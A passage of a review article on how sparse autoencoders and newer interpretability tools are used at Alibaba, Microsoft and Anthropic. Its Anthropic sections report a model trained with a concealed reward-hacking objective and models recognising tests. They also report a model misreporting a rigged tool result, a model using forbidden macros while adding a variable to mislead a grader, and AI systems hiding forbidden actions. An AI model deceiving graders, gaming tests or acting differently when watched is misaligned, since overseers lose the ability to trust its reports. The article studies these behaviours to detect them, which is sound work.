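Part of the correlation may come from benchmark size, though. A random tenth of a 20,000-question benchmark ranks models more reliably than a random tenth of a 200-question one, and each question added to a large benchmark is less likely to activate new latents. Size can't be the whole explanation, since SuperGPQA has 26,529 questions but relatively low redundancy. But the team doesn't report how well the number of questions alone predicts the ranking results, or compare latents with a simpler measure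 of question similarity, such as text embeddings.

The team also measured overlap between benchmarks. Of the latents active on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 63% are also active on MATH, which has harder competition problems. Only 10% of MATH's latents are active on GSM8K. The team's conclusion that a developer who uses MATH can safely drop GSM8K goes further than the evidence. Over a third of GSM8K's latents are not active on MATH, and across 28 pairs drawn from just eight benchmarks, the correlation between overlap and similarity in model scores was only 0.68, or 0.76 after adjusting for general ability.

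### Classifying toxic text and writing safety data

For toxicity, the team used 5,000 labelled texts in each of 13 languages. It set aside 1,000 for testing and used the rest to find latents that fire more often on toxic texts than on clean ones. A text counts as toxic if any selected latent fires on any token. In English, the best layers scored above 0.90 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Latents found in English worked fairly well in Russian and French but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic.

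Using a tenth of the labelled data preserved about 99% of the original performance. The team presents this as a reason to use SAE latents instead of training a classifier, but did not train one for comparison. Anyone with these labels could train a linear probe, which beat SAE latents in Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests. The rule may also raise more false alarms on long texts, as Google's probes did when they used the highest score in a prompt.

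The experiment on safety data has a better baseline. The team wanted to find kinds of harmful request that the existing training examples miss. They first used a language model to pick out safety-relevant latents from their descriptions. They then looked for those that the existing examples never activated, had GPT-4 write new prompts from the descriptions, and kept only prompts that activated the intended latent. The new set activated 99.74% of the target latents, which is unsurprising because the prompts were selected for activating them. The more important test was fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the data.

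| Safety data added to 50,000 general examples | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75% |
| 8,000 existing examples | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 120,000 existing examples | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 untargeted synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 SAE-targeted synthetic | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |

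The targeted data raised overall accuracy by almost 6 percentage points compared with the same amount of untargeted data. The whole gain came from refusing fewer harmless prompts, which is a real improvement. But slightly more attacks succeeded (24% instead of 20%), and someone who read only the accuracy figures would think the model had become better at resisting them.

Alibaba Cloud advertises a roughly 15-fold gain in data efficiency, apparently because 8,000 examples did nearly as well as 120,000. That ratio is fragile because accuracy doesn't rise steadily with the amount of data. With 40,000 existing examples, it was 70.25%, lower than with 8,000. The team also did not have a language model list the kinds of request missing from the data and write examples of them, which would test whether the SAE is necessary.

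### Penalising language latents during training

Steering has to be repeated every time a model runs, so Deng and colleagues tried to remove language mixing through training. They fine-tuned models in the usual way but added a penalty whenever a latent for an unwanted language was too active:

penalty = max(0, f − α)

Here f is the encoder's output for the latent before negative values are set to zero, and α is the average of f on text in the language the model should be writing. Suppose a Chinese latent averages −2 on English text. A value of 1 on an English token incurs a penalty of 3, a value of −0.5 incurs 1.5, and a value of −3 incurs none. With a threshold of zero instead of α, the value of −0.5 would go unpenalised even though it is unusually high. In tests on two models, a threshold of zero generally did worse.

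The researchers tested five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, with three unwanted languages and two sizes of training set. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the SAE penalty reduced language mixing by more than half in 23 of 30 cases. They also tried two methods that don't use an SAE. One lowers the probability of tokens in the unwanted language. The other rewards the model for staying in the right language, as DeepSeek had done with its reasoning model R1.

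The SAE penalty did best overall, but its lead over the token penalty varied. With the larger training set, ordinary fine-tuning left unexpected Chinese in 0.81% of answers from Qwen3-1.7B. The token penalty reduced this to 0.53% and the SAE penalty to 0.22%. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was 0.96% with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.70% with the token penalty and 0.66% with the SAE penalty. The SAE therefore added little on the larger model, which is closer to what a company would sell. Side effects were mixed. With the smaller training set, the SAE penalty lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a general knowledge test by about 2 points and raised its score on a programming test by about 2.

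This is the strongest evidence in favour of Qwen-Scope's approach, because the alternatives were serious. It doesn't show that the direction has to come from an SAE, though. The researchers found their language latents by comparing average activations on text in different languages. They could have used the same text to compute a difference-in-means direction and penalised that, without training an SAE.

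### Making rare failures common enough to learn from

A model sometimes repeats the same text endlessly. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt and learns from their rewards. This repetition is rare, so it seldom appears among these answers, and the model gets little training to avoid it.

The Qwen team first tried to use steering to produce better answers for the model to learn from. This failed because steering could not make the model solve problems that need several precise steps, and it could make the text less fluent. The researchers then realised they could instead use steering to produce bad answers for the model to learn to avoid. Bad behaviour is easier to cause, and clumsy writing does no harm in these answers.

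To find latents linked to repetition, Qwen-Scope took answers stuck in a loop and compared each latent's activation on the first and last appearance of the same token. The design was sensible because any difference was more likely to come from the repetition than from the token itself. Strengthening the latents caused repetition in normal answers, and suppressing them reduced it in faulty ones. The same latents fired when a model repeated a question at the user's request, so a penalty like the one for language mixing might have damaged this useful ability.

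The team therefore steered the model towards repetition for one answer in each group and let it write the others normally. It tested this on three Qwen3 models, the largest being Qwen3-30B-A3B. On about 10,000 held-out prompts, repetition fell much faster and further than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Scores on multilingual mathematics also rose, from 76.6% to 82.4% in the largest model, compared with 77.6% after ordinary training. Instruction-following scores fell by 0.7 to 2.1 points.

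The only comparison was with training that added no bad answers. A programmer could make a repetitive answer without an SAE by copying a paragraph until the answer reached the length limit. Steered answers may be more useful because the model generates the repetition itself, but the experiment didn't test whether that matters.

### Whether Alibaba trained its released models this way

The Qwen team ran these training experiments on research copies of its models. It doesn't say that any publicly available Qwen model was trained this way, and Alibaba Cloud describes the suite as having "potential for model optimization". Deng and colleagues did the language-mixing work partly during internships at Alibaba and used public training data. Their work is good evidence that the company's researchers can use SAEs in training, but weak evidence that they do so for products.

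Baosong Yang, who co-supervised Qwen-Scope, and two other members of its team are core contributors to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Language mixing and endless repetition are also ordinary product faults that a developer would want to fix. Both facts make it plausible that Alibaba uses the method internally, but neither shows that it has used the method to train a model.

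Later documents do not settle the question. The abstract of *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (August 2026) is about efficiency and stability and doesn't mention SAEs. It does say that the new model splits the residual stream into four branches. Each Qwen-Scope SAE reads a single vector, so the team would probably have to adapt the method as well as train new SAEs. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* noted that Alibaba had not yet published a technical report or model card for the flagship Qwen3.8-Max. In September, the company credited that model's latest gains to further post-training and to letting the model design experiments and find its own faults, according to IT168's *阿里公布全模态模型新进展，Qwen4和下代视频模型均在训练中* (2026).

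Alibaba's newest models are a generation later. Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that the company did not release the weights of Qwen4-Max, its November flagship, so outsiders can't train SAEs on it. They can train them on the smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose weights Alibaba released in December, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). An individual has already trained SAEs on Qwen3.8-27B.

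### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (June 2026) compares popular open SAE suites, none of them from these seven developers. It covers Llama Scope, both Gemma Scopes, Qwen-Scope and the researchers' own suite. The comparison isn't a full survey and could easily have missed a small release or a paper without weights.

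Meta and Microsoft have published research with these methods. Meta's researchers trained transcoders that work with the circuit-tracer library, although outsiders made the main SAE suites for Llama. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien and colleagues at Microsoft strengthened latents for refusal in Phi-3 Mini, one of the company's small open models. The model resisted jailbreaks better but did worse on ordinary benchmarks, even on harmless questions, so a company would hesitate to use this kind of steering in a product.

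The known work of this kind on DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models comes from outsiders. Goodfire trained SAEs on DeepSeek's R1 and ran its interpretability methods on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The models' open weights made this possible, but Goodfire's work is not evidence that either developer uses SAEs. To address language mixing in R1, DeepSeek used a reward for staying in the right language, which needs no access to activations.

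Amazon, xAI and Mistral are the hardest to judge. They are missing from a list of popular SAE suites, but that is weak evidence about whether they have published SAE research, and even weaker evidence about what they do internally.

A company's silence about SAEs does not prove that it isn't using them. Alibaba's data licensing is a comparable case. The *Alibaba Transparency Report*, by Stanford researchers, gave the company no points for disclosing what it pays for licensed data, because Alibaba's documentation contained nothing on the subject, but noted that the company appears to have signed licensing deals, including one with China Media Group.

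## Anthropic's use of interpretability to check Claude before release

Anthropic has said more than OpenAI, Google or Alibaba about what SAEs revealed about its own commercial models before their release. It ran a trial audit in early 2025, used SAE latents to study Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, and reported more such work in 2026. By then its researchers had developed other ways to read activations, and one of them did better than SAEs when AI agents repeated the trial audit.

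### A model with a hidden objective

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described an exercise in which they deliberately misaligned a version of Claude, and four teams investigated it without knowing what was wrong with it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model, a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku, was trained in two stages. It was first trained on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper. The fictional paper listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as a preference against telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to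 act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models by exploiting their errors.

Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only chat with the model and didn't find it. The successful teams used SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data, so their success doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed. Some of them might have found the objective through the searches alone.

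Anthropic got a clearer answer by giving the investigation to AI agents, which can repeat it with different sets of tools. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the misaligned model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have served mainly as a complicated search tool for incriminating text, and that SAEs may miss ideas that are rare in their training data or that a model learns by combining information from many documents. A company checking a new model has that model's training data, but doesn't know in advance which rare ideas to include when selecting data to train the SAE.

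### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the recognition of tests

A model that recognises a safety test might behave well only for that reason, in which case the test wouldn't show how it behaves with real users. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* has a long section on "white-box" work, which examines a model's internals, and much of it concerns this problem. In a LessWrong discussion, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card and alignment*, one reader counted 26 pages of white-box work.

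The researchers compared the model's internal representations at different points in post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Hua reports in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that SAE latents related to evaluations, including one for "AI safety", fired more often as post-training went on. The method resembles the one in OpenAI's persona study.

Anthropic then steered against these latents. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes the effect in a test that used a series of emails to tempt the model into blackmail. With the latents suppressed, Claude said much less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases it misbehaved more, though it was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that the model's recognition of tests influenced some of its behaviour even when it didn't mention them.

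Claude sometimes said it suspected a test, so Anthropic didn't need an SAE to discover the problem. The latents added useful evidence, before release, that this recognition had grown during training and could affect Claude's behaviour without appearing in the text. The steering result is harder to interpret, because a latent for "AI safety" might represent ideas about how a safe assistant behaves as well as the suspicion of a test. Suppressing it could then increase misbehaviour even in a model that didn't suspect it was being tested.

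It is also unclear whether the steering required SAEs. Nanda, discussing research on models that recognise tests, said that what worked was subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another. Anthropic used vectors of this kind in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. It took a prompt stating that the model was undergoing testing and a matching prompt that did not, and computed the difference in activations at every layer:

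v = x(test) − x(control)

The researchers steered against v on nine alignment tests, at strengths up to a tenth of the average activation length at the middle layer. On six of the tests, Claude showed almost no awareness of being tested even without steering. On the other three, stronger steering steadily reduced how often Claude mentioned being tested.

These vectors therefore served the same purpose as the SAE latents, with two prompts and no dictionary. They may also share a weakness, since a prompt about testing could also activate representations of good behaviour. Their main limitation is that researchers must suspect test awareness before they can write the prompts. Subtraction did worse in Anthropic's 2024 comparison, which favoured SAEs, but the case for using an SAE looks weak once researchers know what they want to suppress.

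### Later system cards

Anthropic continued to use SAEs in its checks in 2026. The table lists the uses described most clearly in its researchers' accounts and in *White-Box Interpretability*, a web summary of the methods Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | What the SAE was for | What it suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Finding latents that became more active during post-training, then steering with them | Claude's recognition of tests grew and affected some of its behaviour |
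| Claude Opus 4.6 | Isolating groups of relevant latents with contrasting prompts, and tracing a misreported answer | Claude relied on an answer it had already worked out |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Finding latents that influenced particular outputs | Latents for "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion", among others |

An SAE helped Anthropic investigate why Claude Opus 4.6 gave an answer that differed from a tool's output. Researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. Claude answered 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. This could have been a deliberate lie about the tool.

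The researchers used attribution graphs to estimate which SAE latents led to the answer. Latents for "ends with 91" fired while Claude was reading the problem, before the tool returned anything. Claude's answer drew on both numbers, but more strongly on the one it had worked out. Another method suggested that Claude registered the discrepancy only as it gave the wrong report, so the researchers did not think it had planned to deceive. The SAE helped them make this distinction, which matters in a safety audit.

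For Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained an SAE on activations from a layer about two-thirds of the way through a post-training snapshot of the model. It estimated each latent's effect from gradients, much as OpenAI did in its attribution work. As with the deception latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, alarming labels on latents are not evidence that Claude often acts in the ways they describe. The latents are informative only when they influence a particular action.

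For some later models, it is less clear which tool produced a finding. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June 2026, the vendor blog Digital Applied (2026) summarises a finding from training episodes in coding environments that made it tempting to trick the grader. The model showed awareness of being graded in about 24% of these episodes and actively exploited it in 6%. Claude almost never put this awareness into words, and it affected how Claude presented its work but not the code itself. Digital Applied credits "interpretability tooling", which could mean SAEs, probes or the newer methods.

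In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The safety evidence that changed this official judgement came from incidents, not from an SAE.

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The company found that Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That makes checking the model's internals more valuable, whichever tool is used.

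It is hard to find a case where Anthropic retrained, delayed or restricted a model because of an SAE latent. The Sonnet 4.5 work may have affected the release less visibly. Anthropic would have had a strong reason to hesitate if the steered model had behaved much worse than its predecessors, so the result probably offered some reassurance. A check can be part of a company's practice even if its models usually pass. But outsiders can't tell what result would have stopped the release, or whether Anthropic had decided that beforehand.

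### Natural language autoencoders

An SAE gives researchers a list of active latents, but they still have to work out what each one means. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in ordinary sentences.

An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer, V, receives one activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor, R, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation:

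z = V(x)

L = ‖x − R(z)‖²

The text z takes the place of an SAE's latent strengths. If the text leaves out something important, the reconstructor can't recover it, and the reconstruction error rises.

Training has two stages. The first is necessary because language models aren't otherwise trained to take their own mid-layer activations as input in place of words, and untrained copies produce nonsense. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise passages of text, then trained the verbalizer to write each summary from the activation at the passage's last token, and the reconstructor to produce that activation from the summary. After this stage, the reconstructions usually explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations.

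In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow a more accurate reconstruction, and the reconstructor trains at the same time. A penalty for drifting too far from the verbalizer's initial style helps keep the text readable. The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance. For example, if the average squared distance between an activation and the overall average is 0.5, and the NLA's average squared error is 0.15, the NLA explains 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 70% of the variance.

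The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

NLAs take a lot of computing power to run. An SAE's encoder needs one matrix multiplication per activation, while an NLA's verbalizer is a full-sized language model that can write nearly 500 tokens about each activation. Describing every token of a 1,000-token answer could require generating close to half a million tokens.

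### What NLAs found in Claude

The most practical result came from the Opus 4.6 audit. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, such as Russian or Arabic. In one example, the NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude was convinced the user's first language was Russian. This idea was present before the user mentioned vodka, and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

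This persistence made the researchers suspect faulty training examples, with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in the original language. They searched for such examples and found them. An interpretability tool had led them to a specific fault in a commercial model's training data. That is close to the kind of evidence that would show routine use, but the tool was an NLA rather than a sparse autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought it would have been hard to find the same lead with a method that needs a question in advance.

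NLAs also helped in the audit of Mythos Preview. Claude had to complete a programming task without macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. It used one anyway and added a variable indicating that it had not. The NLA's output described the variable as a way to mislead a grader, though Claude had not mentioned a grader or any intent to mislead.

Such descriptions need checking because NLAs can produce false claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no such check for claims about what Claude believes, which are the ones they most want to make.

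The researchers measured test awareness indirectly. They took 50 random tokens from each of Claude's answers, described the activation at each, and counted the answer as aware if any description referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of answers showed awareness in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned being tested. The rate fell when the researchers steered against test awareness, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions also counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

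This is good evidence that the measure tracks something related to test awareness, but the percentages themselves mean little. A grader that wrongly flagged one description in 1,000 would flag about 5% of answers, because it checks 50 descriptions per answer. The measure also missed cases in the blackmail test, where it found less awareness than Claude openly expressed, apparently because few of the random tokens came from the relevant part of a long answer.

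### SAEs and NLAs on the same audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the model with the hidden objective. Their auditing agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could use different combinations of conversation, an SAE, an NLA and a search of the training data. They trained the SAE and the NLA only on general text, without the invented documents. The agent succeeded if its report showed that the model knew its preferences were documented errors in reward models.

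Agents with an NLA could succeed without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. SAEs did not reliably raise the success rate under any condition. They had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none that clearly represented the idea connecting them.

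The NLA had an important advantage in the comparison. Both halves of it started as copies of the misaligned model, so they already contained information from the invented documents, while an SAE starts without that information. The comparison is still a fair practical test, because anyone auditing a real model could use the same advantage, but it is less informative about which method better describes the activations.

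The choice of layer also helped, because the researchers used one where an earlier Anthropic study had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on later layers mentioned individual habits but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose, and training an NLA for every layer would take far more computing power.

The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. When agents could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, searching worked so well that the NLA was almost a distraction.

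The researchers still used SAEs to check the new method. They tested whether active SAE latents supported the NLA's claims and generally found strong agreement. They warn that agreement is hard to measure because the claims are often more specific than any latent.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's other new tool gives single words instead of sentences. It builds on the logit lens, an older method that treats a mid-layer activation as if it came from the last layer and converts it into next-token scores. The logit lens can fail in early layers, where the model may represent a word in a different direction from the one that produces it in the last layer.

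The Jacobian lens corrects for the difference. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each entry of a later activation changes when each entry of an earlier one rises slightly. The method averages these tables over many tokens into one matrix per layer, J, and applies it before the conversion:

scores = U J x

U is the matrix the model uses to turn its last activation into a score for every token. Suppose the last layer represents "Paris" as (0, 1) and "blue" as (1, 0), while an early layer represents "Paris" as (1, 0). The logit lens would decode the early activation as "blue". If later layers turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), J does too, so the Jacobian lens decodes the early activation as "Paris".

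The lens needs no dictionary or labels because every result is already a word, but it is less expressive because a concept such as "the user is testing me" has no single token. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) published an improved version in *Circuits Updates*. Some tokens give very noisy Jacobians that spoil the average, so they grouped similar activations, computed a matrix for each group and learned how much weight to give each one, which mostly meant discarding the bad groups. In their tests, the new lens more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

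Outside researchers disagree about the original lens. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* calls it a straightforward improvement on the logit lens that takes very little compute to use once someone has computed the matrices. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. At the remaining layer, it did better by only one place in the ranking of tokens. More data and several other changes did not help. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, so the lens may work better on modern ones, but the result is a good reason to test it on each new model before relying on it.

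### More open than in 2024

That replication was possible partly because Anthropic now shares more of its tools than it did in 2024.

| | SAEs, 2024 | NLAs, 2026 | Jacobian lens, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own code | Withheld | Released | Released |
| Trained versions for open models | None from Anthropic | Released | Released for the improved lens |
| Trained versions for Claude | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
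| Online access | One steered latent for 24 hours, and a limited trial | Open models on Neuronpedia | Open models on Neuronpedia |

A Hacker News commenter noted that the NLAs cover Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B, and was pleased that Anthropic had "finally" engaged with the open-weights community. Neuronpedia also invites users to train new NLAs and submit them to the site. The Hugging Face page *Jacobian Lens* offers matrices for the lens, computed with Anthropic's public library, under the MIT licence.

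This change spares outsiders the work of rebuilding each method from a paper. Anthropic's protection of Claude has changed much less. Nobody outside the company can run an NLA on the activations behind the Russian answers or the hidden macro, and publishing tools for other companies' models reveals little about Claude. Anthropic could have published SAEs for those models in 2024, so its policy seems to have changed.

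### Still developing SAEs in June

Anthropic was still working on SAEs when it introduced NLAs. In the same month, its *Circuits Updates* (2026) included work by Goel, Kauvar and Turner, who found that a feature's connections to later parts of a model help predict whether the feature will steer it.

The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* calls SAEs "a valuable tool" for studying safety-related behaviour in its models. It describes a regular procedure in which researchers find a conversation where Claude behaved worryingly, identify the important latents, and then use those latents as probes on other conversations or in attribution graphs. This is the best evidence that SAEs had become a working tool at Anthropic, because it describes routine use rather than a single experiment.

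The same note describes the procedure as awkward. An SAE produces a separate list of latents for every token, and many of these latents concern grammar or particular words. Der, Kamath and Thompson, in the company's fellowship programme, tried averaging the activations over a whole conversational turn and training an SAE on the averages. If 50 latents are active at a time, an ordinary SAE gives 15,000 activations to read for a 300-token answer, while a turn-averaged one gives 50.

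They tested this on Qwen 2.5 7B. In one example, the model said that 95 was the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The strongest latents in the ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest one in the turn-averaged SAE was about wrong answers to number puzzles, which is much closer to what an auditor would want to know.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the two kinds of SAE on a larger set of turns. It preferred the turn-averaged latents as a full description of the turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn out of ten from the latents alone, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95% with ordinary ones, which often pick out exact phrases. Averaging also removes information about when something happened within a turn. An auditor could use the turn-averaged SAE to find a suspicious answer, then an ordinary one to find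 the suspicious part of it.

### The change of priorities in December

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its original aim of understanding neural networks completely. For years it had tried to do this by breaking them into readable components and explaining how these interact. Over the previous year it had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing what models think at other levels of detail. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier.

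Lindsey's reasons come mostly from recent models. The written reasoning of Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows less of what they are doing than that of earlier models, so monitors that read activations have become more urgent. Claude and other AI systems had also misbehaved seriously, including by launching cyberattacks on real people and systems and trying to hide forbidden actions. Explaining such an incident often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" at the time, and the team has recently spent much of its effort on these investigations.

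SAEs had been so attractive because the original aim was a complete account of a model, which requires a complete list of its features. The new priorities are compatible with continuing to use SAEs, because investigating one incident takes only the few latents that matter in it, and the June procedure already used SAEs in this way.

Other methods remove much of the reason to favour SAEs. An NLA can suggest an explanation in plain sentences, and a pair of prompts can provide a steering vector. Ordinary neurons are now a candidate too. In November, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using their descriptions and the Jacobian lens, then compared fine-tuned models with their base versions to find the neurons behind trained-in behaviour. An SAE is useful to an investigator working to a release date only if it saves time or provides a check that these methods can't, as it did when Claude ignored the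 rigged tool.
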